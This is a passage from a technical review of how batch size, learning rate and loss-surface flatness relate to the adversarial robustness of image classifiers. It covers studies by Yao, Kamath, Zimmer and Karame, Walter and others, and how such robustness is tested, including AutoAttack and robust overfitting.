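Keskar and colleagues had avoided computing Hessian eigenvalues because it required too much computation. Yao and colleagues used power iteration, which finds the largest eigenvalue without building the full matrix. The method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian. If the matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (4, 1), then (16, 1), then (64, 1). The vector soon points almost entirely along the direction with the largest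 eigenvalue, and the factor by which each multiplication stretches it gives that eigenvalue.

On the first CIFAR-10 network, the largest eigenvalue was 125 times higher at a batch size of 2,048 than at 16. The next 19 eigenvalues were also larger at large batch sizes. Some of this difference may reflect how confident the networks were, because higher confidence lowers the curvature of the loss. The stopping rule set a maximum training loss but no minimum, so the small-batch networks may have ended with a lower loss and therefore a flatter loss surface around them.

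Yao and colleagues also tested the link in the other direction, by adversarially training already trained networks for five to ten epochs at an unchanged batch size. On a third CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 4.5% to 63.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.5% to 71.8%. The Hessian eigenvalues also fell. But adversarial training improves robustness directly, so the lower curvature could be a side effect.

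They themselves warned that curvature in the weights has no general connection with robustness to changes in the input. Their example was least squares, which for one weight θ and one input x has the loss:

L = (θx − y)²

The second derivative of the loss is 2x² with respect to the weight θ and 2θ² with respect to the input x. If θ is 10, x is 0.1 and the correct answer y is 1, the curvature is very low in the weight (0.02) and very high in the input (200). Raising the weight by 0.01 changes the output from 1 to 1.001, while raising the input by 0.01 changes it to 1.1. Here the curvature in the weight depends only on the data, so measuring it would not help predict how the model responds to an attack.

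They therefore looked for a more direct explanation and measured the gradient and curvature of the loss with respect to the input pixels. Smaller values should make a network more robust, but robustness fell along with both measures. When the batch size for the first CIFAR-10 network rose from 32 to 512, the average input gradient on the test images fell from 23.6 to 10.4 and the input curvature fell by more than half, yet robust accuracy dropped from 31.2% to 12.9%. On the second network, both measures and robust accuracy fell by more than half between batch sizes of 256 and 2,048.

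Yao and colleagues suggested that large-batch networks might have less stable decision boundaries. The loss gradient is in fact a poor guide to the distance from the boundary, because it also depends on confidence. With two classes, if p is the probability of the correct answer and s is the difference between the two classes' scores, then:

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) · gradient of s

If one network has p = 99.9% and a score gradient of length 100, and another has p = 90% and a score gradient of length 1, the loss gradient has length 0.1 in both. The score differences are about 6.9 and 2.2. If the scores change at a steady rate, the boundary is 0.069 away in the first network and 2.2 away in the second, so a perturbation about 32 times smaller is enough to cross it in the first network.

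### Holding the ratio constant

Yao and colleagues said they trained with different batch sizes "under the same conditions" but did not state the learning rate. If they used a single learning rate, as this suggests, the ratio of learning rate to batch size was 128 times lower at a batch size of 2,048 than at 16. The ImageNet experiments showed that leaving the learning rate unchanged can create a large gap in clean accuracy that better settings remove, and the same could be true of robustness.

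Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, tested this possibility. They trained two networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, with three ways of setting the learning rate:

| Setting | Learning rate at B = 64 | Learning rate at B = 2,048 | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.01, halved every 5 epochs | 0.01, halved every 5 epochs | 0.9 |
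| Fixed learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| Constant ratio | 0.01 | 0.32 | None |

The benchmark copied a schedule that Yao and colleagues had given for their adversarial training experiments. It held the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant at 0.00015625 (0.01 divided by 64). Jastrzębski and others had argued in 2017 that holding this ratio constant leads to flatter minima. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2018) describes flat regions as the typical result of either a large learning rate or a small batch.

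With the benchmark settings, Kamath and colleagues found the same trend as in 2018. Clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM fell as the batch size grew, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose. Their robust accuracies differed from the original ones, which is unsurprising on MNIST because they attacked with ε = 0.3 and the 2018 results are for 0.1 and 0.2.

At a constant ratio, the trend almost disappeared. Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the largest eigenvalue all stayed roughly level as the batch size increased. This was true under FGSM and PGD, and for all the networks tested. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the remaining differences is hard to judge.

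This is good evidence that batch size alone does not determine robustness, but weaker evidence about why. Kamath and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gives 62,500 updates at a batch size of 64 and 2,000 at 2,048. With a fixed learning rate, the large-batch network therefore made far fewer updates and also had less gradient noise. Keeping the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant compensated for both, so the experiment cannot show whether noise or the total movement of the weights matters more.

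The benchmark limits training even more because it halves the learning rate every five epochs. All 100 epochs together amount to about 10 epochs at the initial rate. For the largest CIFAR-10 batch in the table, that is roughly 200 updates at the initial rate, before counting momentum. Some of the decline in the benchmark could therefore come from unfinished training.

The retest differs from the original experiment, which required every network to reach a loss of 0.001. Kamath and colleagues did not combine that stopping rule with a constant ratio. Their result makes the learning rate a likely cause of the 2018 decline, but a decisive test would change the learning rate and keep the original stopping rule.

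The learning rate also cannot keep growing in proportion to batch size, because large steps eventually make training unstable. Yao and colleagues had tried this linear scaling on the first CIFAR-10 network, though they reported only clean accuracy. At a batch size of 8,000, accuracy was 75.2% with scaling and 75.6% without it. At 10,000 and above, accuracy with scaling was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

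### Momentum and later support

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam extended their work a year later in *How do SGD hyperparameters in natural training affect adversarial robustness?* (2020). They state that Yao and colleagues had let the ratio vary. They compared momentum values of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at a fixed learning rate. Higher momentum improved clean accuracy, lowered the largest eigenvalue and in most cases made the network more robust. At a constant ratio, momentum made little difference.

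Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by about ten, so it should help a large-batch network whose steps are too small. But it did not help at the constant ratio, although it should have if robustness kept rising with the ratio. A better explanation is that robustness suffers when steps are too small for the batch size, and that larger steps add little once they are adequate. In the 2018 results, raising the batch size from 16 to 64 did not reduce robustness, which also fits this explanation if the learning rate was the same throughout.

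*Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023) derives a theorem for adversarial training in which robustness on new data likewise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size and not on batch size itself. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, higher learning rates gave higher robust accuracy.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for networks trained with SGD. Under its assumptions, a higher learning rate lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. The argument applies near the end of training and may fail earlier, when training is very unstable, or with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. This mechanism can be only part of the explanation, since Yao and colleagues found that input curvature did not change consistently with robustness across batch sizes.

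### A network that became sharper and more robust

Yao and colleagues had linked a rising Hessian eigenvalue to falling robustness on every network they tested. In 2019, Kamath and colleagues found an exception in a network with four small convolutional layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST at a fixed learning rate. As the batch size grew, the largest eigenvalue rose as usual, but accuracy under both FGSM and PGD attacks with ε = 0.3 also rose.

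One such network is enough to show that higher curvature in the weights does not always make a network easier to fool, but not that large batches are good for robustness. At a batch size of 2,048, the network was updated 2,700 times, compared with about 86,000 at 64. A network that has trained less can be less accurate on clean images and still withstand an attack better, as some of the federated models did. The attack was also very strong for this dataset. A change of 0.3 is harmless in a black-and-white digit, but it can obscure the shades of grey that distinguish a shirt from a coat.

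In the 2020 paper, Kamath and colleagues present the same exception again and conclude that the Hessian alone cannot explain changes in robustness. Their constant-ratio results fit either view, since both curvature and robustness stayed level. Two quantities that respond to the same setting usually change together, whether or not one causes the other.

### One step or ten

The 2018 comparison of batch sizes relied on the one-step FGSM. Yao and colleagues report that a ten-step version made no difference in this comparison, but they do not give the figures. Elsewhere in the paper, the number of steps mattered a great deal:

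| Network, trained on clean images | No attack | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third CIFAR-10 network | 79.5% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| MNIST network | 99.3% | 60.4% | 77.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the ten-step attack left less than a third as many correct answers. The same reduction would have lowered the first CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at a batch size of 16 from 30% to about 9%, making the advantage over large batches much smaller.

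The MNIST result is stranger because the ten-step attack was weaker than the single-step one. An attacker with ten steps can do at least as well as an attacker with one by keeping the best image found so far. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, recommends checking that attacks with many steps beat those with one, because when they don't, something is usually wrong with the attack. Yao and colleagues describe their attack only as FGSM repeated ten times, so the size of each step is unclear.

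The guide also advises against using FGSM as the only attack. Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this by adding PGD. Their fixed-rate and benchmark networks still became less robust at larger batch sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trend therefore does not depend on a one-step attack, though the exact size of the 2018 effect is less certain.

### When confidence hides a weakness

Even PGD can overestimate robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two causes: a fixed step size and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident.

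Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 300, 100 and 50. When it converts these scores into probabilities, the first is so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1 and the others to 0. The gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the network's choices unchanged, but the first class would now have a probability of 82% and the attack would work normally.

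Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost all the entries in its input gradients were zero, and PGD achieved little. Dividing the network's scores by a constant restored the gradients and revealed much lower robustness. They proposed an alternative loss that is unaffected by such scaling. In its simplest form, for an image that the network classifies correctly, it is:

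loss = −(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores above, this is −200/250 = −0.8. Dividing all the scores by 100 gives −2/2.5, which is also −0.8.

This problem could affect the comparison of batch sizes, because Yao and colleagues trained their networks almost to zero loss. If the small-batch networks ended with more extreme confidence, FGSM would have failed on more of their images, making those networks look more robust. There is no direct evidence that this happened. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to a probability of about 99.9%, and the gradient vanishes only at far higher confidence. But many images could still have zero gradients when the average loss is 0.001, so a new test should count them.

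### What a modern test would need

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses a targeted form of the new loss. Both start with a step size of 2ε. At set points, if progress has stalled, they halve the step size and return to the best image found so far. The third attack looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so it works even when gradients vanish. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

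The choice of attack can change the result by as much as batch size does. Across 43 networks trained to resist attacks, average accuracy was 54.8% under the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy and 48.5% under self-adjusting PGD with the new loss. This gap of about six points is as large as the whole effect that Yao and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of more than 50 published defences.

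The attack must also not be so strong that every network scores near zero, because then no difference can appear. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), for instance, a transfer attack left a single network with 0% accuracy at five of six momentum settings. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) avoids this by attacking normally trained networks at a strength of ε = 2/255 instead of the usual 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

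Testing a range of perturbation sizes also helps expose a faulty attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends increasing ε until the attack succeeds on every image. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is probably failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. Yao and colleagues tested only two perturbation sizes per network, too few to show whether accuracy would level off.

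*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that adversarial examples generated in large batches were weaker. A fair comparison would therefore attack every network with the same batch size, regardless of the batch size used in training.

The number of test images limits how small a difference a study can detect. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack at several sizes on 1,024 validation images. At 30% robust accuracy, the margin of error is almost 3 points either way with 1,024 images, compared with 0.9 points with 10,000. The smaller sample would easily reveal a fall from 30% to 4%, but it could miss a difference of two or three points.

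The most useful training experiment would tune the learning rate at each batch size and train every network until its loss fell within the same fixed range. It would repeat each run from several random starting points and report how many of the originally correct images the network still classified correctly under attack. A second set of runs could hold the number of updates constant while varying the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which would help separate the effect of noise from that of too little training.

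## Sharp minima under transfer and query attacks

The 2018 comparison and its retest used white-box attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame varied the batch size and tested networks against transfer and query attacks, which do not need the target's weights. Larger batches made networks harder to fool with transferred examples but made some ensembles easier to fool with queries.

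### Networks trained apart and combined at the end

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, at seven batch sizes from 32 to 2,048. All other settings stayed at their defaults, including a learning rate of 0.1. They tested single networks and ensembles of three, five and seven networks, which average their members' scores for each class before choosing an answer. In some ensembles every member trained on all the data from different starting weights, while in others each member trained on a separate share of the data, either drawn at random or with an uneven mix of classes.

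Zimmer and Karame use "distributed" to mean training each network on a separate share of the data. The networks never exchange gradients or weights and are combined only to make predictions, so this is neither data parallelism nor local SGD. A batch size of 2,048 therefore means 2,048 images for each network, however many networks there are.

Both attacks used 1,000 test images and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The transfer attack used ten substitute networks of various designs, all trained with default settings, and searched for altered images in regions where the substitutes' loss was high and changed smoothly. The query attack, AutoAttack's Square Attack, tried random square-shaped changes using at most 500 queries.

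### Opposite trends

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images classified correctly with no attack, under the transfer attack and under the query attack.

| Classifier | B = 32 | B = 128 | B = 512 | B = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94 / 0 / 36 | 95 / 0 / 34 | 94 / 2 / 33 | 91 / 27 / 28 |
| Seven networks, all data | 95 / 0 / 48 | 96 / 0 / 48 | 95 / 1 / 49 | 93 / 27 / 47 |
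| Seven networks, random shares | 90 / 11 / 51 | 85 / 66 / 44 | 73 / 67 / 35 | 69 / 65 / 28 |

Averaged across ensemble sizes, accuracy under transfer attack at a batch size of 2,048 was 26% for ensembles trained on all the data and about 64% for those trained on separate shares. At a batch size of 32, it was 0% and 7%. Under query attack, accuracy stayed about level for ensembles trained on all the data (46% and 45%) but fell from 48% to 30% for those trained on separate shares.

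The average clean accuracy of the ensembles trained on separate shares also fell, from 91% to 72%. At a batch size of 32, about 53% of the images they classified correctly were still classified correctly under the query attack. If that proportion had held at 2,048, their accuracy under attack would have been 38%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for roughly half of the fall to 30% in accuracy under attack, and greater vulnerability for the rest.

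The single network's fall from 36% to 28% under query attack is weaker evidence, because accuracy can evidently differ by eight points without any change in the settings. Four of Zimmer and Karame's tables include the default settings, and they report a single network's accuracy under query attack as 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%.

### Too few updates again

The learning rate did not rise with the batch size, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size was 64 times lower at 2,048 than at 32. The larger batch size also meant fewer updates. Each member of a seven-network ensemble had about 5,700 training images after some were set aside for validation, which gives about 36,000 updates in 200 epochs at a batch size of 32 and only 600 at 2,048. A clean accuracy of 69% would be expected from networks that had not finished training.

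Unfinished training might also make a network easier to fool directly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar et al., 2026) found that longer training significantly improved robustness, even without adversarial training. Batch normalization, a standard part of ResNet-18, suppressed this gain.

However, the lower ratio of learning rate to batch size does not seem to explain everything. A learning rate of 0.1 at a batch size of 2,048 has the same ratio as 0.00625 at 128. The nearest rates that Zimmer and Karame tried at 128 were 0.004 and 0.008. Single networks trained at these rates classified 5% and 1% of the images correctly under transfer attack, compared with 27% at 2,048. Their clean accuracy was only one or two points higher than at 2,048. Larger batches may therefore have had a separate effect, although the training runs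 could stop early and may not have reached the same stage.

Lowering the learning rate at a fixed batch size produced the same two trends. The ImageNet experiments varied only the learning rate. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attack from 11% to 20% and lowered accuracy under query attack from 34% to 12%. Clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

They also searched for settings that would resist both attacks, varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay together. The best single network used a batch size of 1,024 and got 51% right under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. The best ensemble trained on random shares used a batch size of 32 with a very low learning rate and got 62% and 44%. So a network can resist transferred examples well without large-batch training. Adversarial training still beat the best single network by 18 points under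 transfer attack and 38 under query attack.

### Why rough networks might resist transferred examples

Zimmer and Karame explain the two trends by the curvature of the loss with respect to the input pixels. Here, a network is rough if this curvature is high and smooth if it is low. They argue that large batches and low learning rates lead to sharp minima, and that networks at sharp minima are rough.

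A transferred example works if a change that raises the substitute's loss also raises the target's. For a small change of a given length along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately:

length of the change × length of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

If the cosine is 0.25, the target's loss rises a quarter as fast as it would if the attacker knew the target's own gradient, and if it is 0, the change has no first-order effect. When Zimmer and Karame compared a fixed substitute with targets trained at different learning rates, the median cosine was around 0.25 at high rates and approached 0 at low ones. This is direct evidence that the attacker's gradients matched the rougher, low-rate targets poorly.

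They also offer a mathematical argument, but it does not support their conclusion as it stands. It sets an upper limit on the probability that an example fools both networks. The target's contribution to the limit is its average loss divided by:

m − εb(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²

Here m is the smallest loss the target has on a wrong label, ε is the size of the attack, b is a bound on the length of the gradient, S is the highest similarity between the two networks' gradients, and σ is the target's roughness. A larger σ makes this expression smaller, which raises the limit, although Zimmer and Karame state that the limit falls as the target gets rougher.

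With invented values of m = 4, ε = 1, b = 1, S = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the expression is 1.71. Doubling the roughness σ to 1 reduces it to 1.21. If the similarity S also falls to 0, it is 1.29, which is below 1.71, so the limit is still higher than at the start. The limit falls only if the gradients become different enough to outweigh the added roughness. The measured cosines therefore support the explanation better than the proof does.

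The mismatch also depends on the attacker's choices. All ten substitutes used default settings, including a batch size of 128, so the results may partly reflect how far each target's training departed from the defaults. An attacker who suspected large-batch training could train substitutes the same way. Newer attacks also allow for a mismatch. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* describes one that perturbs the substitute's weights and internal features to cover a range of plausible targets. This attack outperformed earlier transfer attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

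In a query attack, the attacker tests every change on the target itself, so a mismatch with substitutes is irrelevant. Roughness then helps the attacker because curvature adds to the increase in loss. If the loss has slope g and curvature σ in the direction of the attack, a change of size δ raises it by about gδ + σδ²/2. With a slope of 2, raising the loss by 1 takes a change of 0.5 if the curvature is zero, but about 0.37 if the curvature is 4.

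### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

The idea that flat minima make a network robust rests on a simple fact about linear models. If a model multiplies its input x by a weight w, enlarging the input by a small fraction δ has the same effect as enlarging the weight by that fraction:

w(x + δx) = (w + δw)x

Multiplying a weight by an input gives the same result whether the weight or the input grows by 1%. With w = 3 and x = 2, increasing the input gives 3 × 2.02 = 6.06, and increasing the weight gives 3.03 × 2 = 6.06. At a flat minimum, the loss hardly changes when the weights change slightly, so it should hardly change when the input changes slightly. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) start from this argument in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* and work out how much of it holds in a real network.

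Flatness averages over many examples, whereas an attacker changes each image differently. This difficulty, raised earlier, arises even in the linear model. Petzka, Adilova and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, consider two nearly identical images that an attacker moves in perpendicular directions. If the images are 0.01 apart and each moves by 0.1, a single matrix that produces both changes must turn a difference of 0.01 into one of 0.14, a 14-fold stretch. The limit that flatness places on the loss grows with the square of this factor, so it is about 200 times looser and almost useless. Averaging can also hide a large rise in one image's loss.

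Walter and colleagues avoid the averaging by measuring flatness separately at each image. To deal with nonlinearity, they split the network before its last layer. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of features, φ(x), and the last layer multiplies the features by weights w to give a score for each class. Because the last layer is linear in the features, a change in the features can still be rewritten as a change in w.

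Nonlinearity matters in the first part, which may stretch a small change to the image into a large change in the features. Let L be the most by which it can stretch any change and r the smallest length of the feature list. If the attacker changes the image by a distance δ, the equivalent relative change in the last layer's weights, Δ, is at most:

Δ ≤ Lδ / r

If δ = 0.1, L = 5 and r = 10, the attack is equivalent to changing the weights by at most 5%. If L = 100, it may be equivalent to changing them by 100%, and flatness near the trained weights no longer helps much in predicting the result.

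*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses a similar translation between inputs and weights to argue that data augmentation leads to flatter minima. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Mason-Williams and colleagues' measurements, in which augmentation led to much sharper minima.

### A guarantee that holds only near the image

Once the attack has become a weight change, a Taylor expansion limits how much it can raise the loss:

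rise in loss ≤ Δ · |w| · |gradient| + (Δ²/2) · κ + a term in Δ³

The gradient is taken with respect to the last layer's weights. κ is that layer's relative sharpness, which is the squared size of its weights times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It is a version of the measure that other papers call relative flatness. Walter and colleagues drop the gradient term, arguing that the gradient is zero at a minimum. A lower κ then guarantees a larger distance within which the loss stays below a chosen limit.

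This distance stays finite even if κ is zero, because the third term remains and increases with the cube of the attack's size. Flatness therefore guarantees stability only in a neighbourhood of the image where it was measured. Walter and colleagues do not present their formula as a tight practical guarantee.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the step that drops the gradient term. At a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient is zero, but individual examples can still have nonzero gradients.

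His counterexample has three training examples, two in class A and one in class B, all with the input 1. The training loss is lowest when the model gives class A a probability of 2/3. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to class A's logit is −1/3 for each class A example and 2/3 for the class B example, so the gradients sum to zero although none of them is zero. Changing the input of a class A example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023. Walter and colleagues' formula allows a rise of only 0.000011, less than a two-hundredth of that.

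The missing gradient term also matters in real networks. Opazo took five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and moved the features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the change was 0.1% of the features' length, the gradient term was typically about 11 times the curvature term. Under his corrected bound, which keeps the gradient term, low curvature still limits the damage from a small attack, but only if the gradient at that image is also small.

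He also showed that this simplified version of relative sharpness can change without any change in the network's predictions. Adding the same amount to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a model with one feature and class weights of 2 and 0, adding 10 gives weights of 12 and 10. The squared size of the weights rises from 4 to 244, and relative sharpness rises 61-fold. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described also changes measured sharpness without changing the function.

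### A flatter network with the same weaknesses

Walter and colleagues tested their theory by changing the sharpness of trained networks without retraining them. They multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s, ranging from 0.25 to 50. As in the earlier two-class example, a larger s makes the network more confident and its loss flatter without changing its answers. They used four image-classifier designs, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

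Under a weak attack, the loss rose much less in the flatter networks. In the example Walter and colleagues plotted with s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant for most of the attack, then rose sharply at a certain distance from the image. They call the stable region a basin. Images with lower sharpness had wider basins, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. The basins were still too narrow to stop an attacker from changing the network's answer.

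Under a stronger attack, PGD with ten steps and ε = 8/255, scaling appeared to make the network much more robust. The original ResNet-18 got 0% of the attacked images right, while the version with s = 100 got 93% right, the same as its accuracy on clean images. But when Walter and colleagues tested the scaled versions on adversarial examples made for the original network, every one still worked. Scaling had left all the adversarial examples in place and only flattened the loss so much that PGD had no useful gradient to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated the same problem by dividing a network's scores by a constant.

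Differences in confidence could distort comparisons of batch size in the same way. Testing each network on adversarial examples made on a less confident copy of it would reveal the distortion.

An adversarially trained ResNet had much wider basins than the ordinary network, so Walter and colleagues tested it with an attack 20 times larger. Yet its curvature was similar, and if anything higher (1.0 against 0.6), which they attribute to its lower confidence. However, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports that among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones tend to lie in flatter minima.

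### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

Adversarial examples can lie in flat regions, so flatness does not guarantee safety. Walter and colleagues followed images through a ten-step PGD attack and found that sharpness rose steeply and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the images through a sharp region into a flat one. They call this flat region the "uncanny valley", a name they had already used in *The Uncanny Valley* (2024).

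The formula for relative sharpness explains the pattern. For one image, it is:

κ = |w|² · |φ(x)|² · Σ p(1 − p)

The last factor is the confidence term from Taleghani and colleagues' formula, where p is the probability of each class. This term does not depend on whether the network is right. The table gives the sum for a network with two classes.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Σ p(1 − p) |
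|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.02 |

An attack moves an image down the rows of the table. Sharpness peaks at the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, and then returns to its original level if the weights and features stay about the same size. PGD keeps raising the loss past the boundary, which pushes the image into a region where the network is almost certain of the wrong answer.

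The same rise and fall appeared in the four layers before the last in one image classifier, and in examples from three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, during attacks on their prompts. In a preliminary test, a simple threshold on relative sharpness distinguished clean images from adversarial ones 92% of the time. Walter and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the threshold. Such an attacker might evade it by stopping the attack at a point where the sharpness matched that of clean images.

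These results show that flatness at a point does not indicate that the network's answer there is correct. They are less decisive about flat minima, because sharpness at an adversarial example differs from average sharpness over the training data. A network could have both a flat minimum and distant decision boundaries. The scaling experiment is stronger evidence about flat minima, since it made the minimum flatter without moving the boundaries.

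### Whether the two curvatures rise together

Zimmer and Karame's explanation depends on the assumption that curvature in the weights and curvature in the input rise and fall together. They checked this on 100 CIFAR-10 images by varying the learning rate, and lower rates did give rougher networks. They did not report the same check for batch size, and Yao and colleagues had found that input curvature fell as the batch grew.

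A model with one weight w and one input x shows why both results are possible. It gives the correct class a probability p that depends on the product wx. The curvature of its loss is x²p(1 − p) with respect to the weight and w²p(1 − p) with respect to the input. The table uses x = 1.

| Weight w | p | Curvature in the weight | Curvature in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 |
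| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |

Both curvatures contain the factor p(1 − p), so a change in confidence tends to move them in the same direction, as it does between the last two rows. But the input curvature also grows with the square of the weight, so the loss can curve more sharply in the input even as the minimum gets flatter in the weight. This happens from the first row to the third.

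The decision boundary is at x = 0 in every row, so an attacker must move the input by 1 to change the answer. Neither curvature measures that distance. At the boundary, the input curvature is w²/4, which rises from 0.06 in the first row to 4 in the last. The more confident model can be flat near the image only because its loss bends sharply farther away. Walter and colleagues likewise conclude that full-sized networks stay robust beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the data only if the loss curves sharply farther out.

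The link between the two curvatures can hold under additional conditions. The proof in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* requires that a certain ratio, summed over the layers, not fall as the learning rate rises. The ratio compares the size of each layer's inputs with the layer's weights and with how strongly those inputs respond to the image. In the one-weight model it corresponds to x²/w², which falls from 4 to 0.25 between the first row and the third. The paper also concerns the stability of explanations, such as maps of the pixels that influenced an answer, which an attack can alter without changing the answer.

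Walter and colleagues did not vary the batch size, so we cannot tell from their experiments why Zimmer and Karame's large-batch ensembles were easier to fool with queries. Roughness is one possible reason. Another is that incomplete training left more images close to a decision boundary, where even a smooth network is easy to fool. Measuring the smallest change to an image that alters each network's prediction, at equal clean accuracy, would help distinguish these explanations.

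## Adversarial training with large batches

The networks in the last two sections were mostly trained on clean images and attacked afterwards. Adversarial training attacks the network before every update and trains it on the altered images. Each update then takes several times as much computation, which gives developers a strong reason to spread the work over many devices. But adversarial training also causes a kind of overfitting that makes it risky to address the problems of large batches by training longer.

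### An attack inside every update

Adversarial training looks for weights w that keep the loss low even on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimize over w: average over images of [ maximum over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the image x of at most ε per pixel. The inner loop searches for δ, usually with PGD, while the weights stay fixed. The outer loop then updates the weights using the gradient on the altered images. A K-step attack computes K gradients with respect to the pixels, one after another, and the update computes one more with respect to the weights. With K = 10, training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

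Training with shorter attacks saves time but makes the network less robust. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different lengths and tested it at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy was 33.5% after training with one-step attacks, 47.9% with four steps, 50.8% with ten and 51.3% with sixteen.

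The steps of one attack have to run in order, but many devices can run attacks on different images at the same time. The devices need to communicate only once per update, to average the gradients for the weights, so communication takes a smaller share of the time when attacks are longer.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training harms adversarially trained image classifiers, although ordinary ones usually tolerate it well. Accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while on training images it keeps rising. Rice et al. named this robust overfitting and documented it on four datasets. The table shows accuracy on test images under PGD attack.

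| Data | ε | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Keskar and colleagues had found no such peak in ordinary training. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none alone worked better than stopping early. Choosing when to stop by testing on 1,000 held-out images came within 0.2 points of the best result. With early stopping, plain adversarial training slightly beat the published result of TRADES, a newer method, so some of the field's apparent progress had come from the choice of when to stop training.

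Hoffer and colleagues proposed training with large batches for more epochs, until the number of updates matched that of small-batch training, but robust overfitting complicates this remedy. When Gowal and colleagues doubled training from 200 to 400 epochs at a batch size of 128, robust accuracy fell from 50.8% to 50.2%, even though they kept the best version of the network from each run. These results don't show whether the decline depends on the number of epochs or updates. If it depends on epochs, a large-batch network could start to overfit before it has made enough updates.

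### Why the decline follows a cut in the learning rate

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, explain the timing with an upper limit on the loss under attack on new data. One term in this limit depends on how widely gradient noise scatters the weights in directions where the loss curves steeply. If λ is the curvature in one direction, σ² the variance of the weights along it, γ the variance of the gradient noise, η the learning rate and κ the momentum, then:

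λσ² = [η / (1 − κ)] · γ / [2 − ηλ/(1 + κ)]

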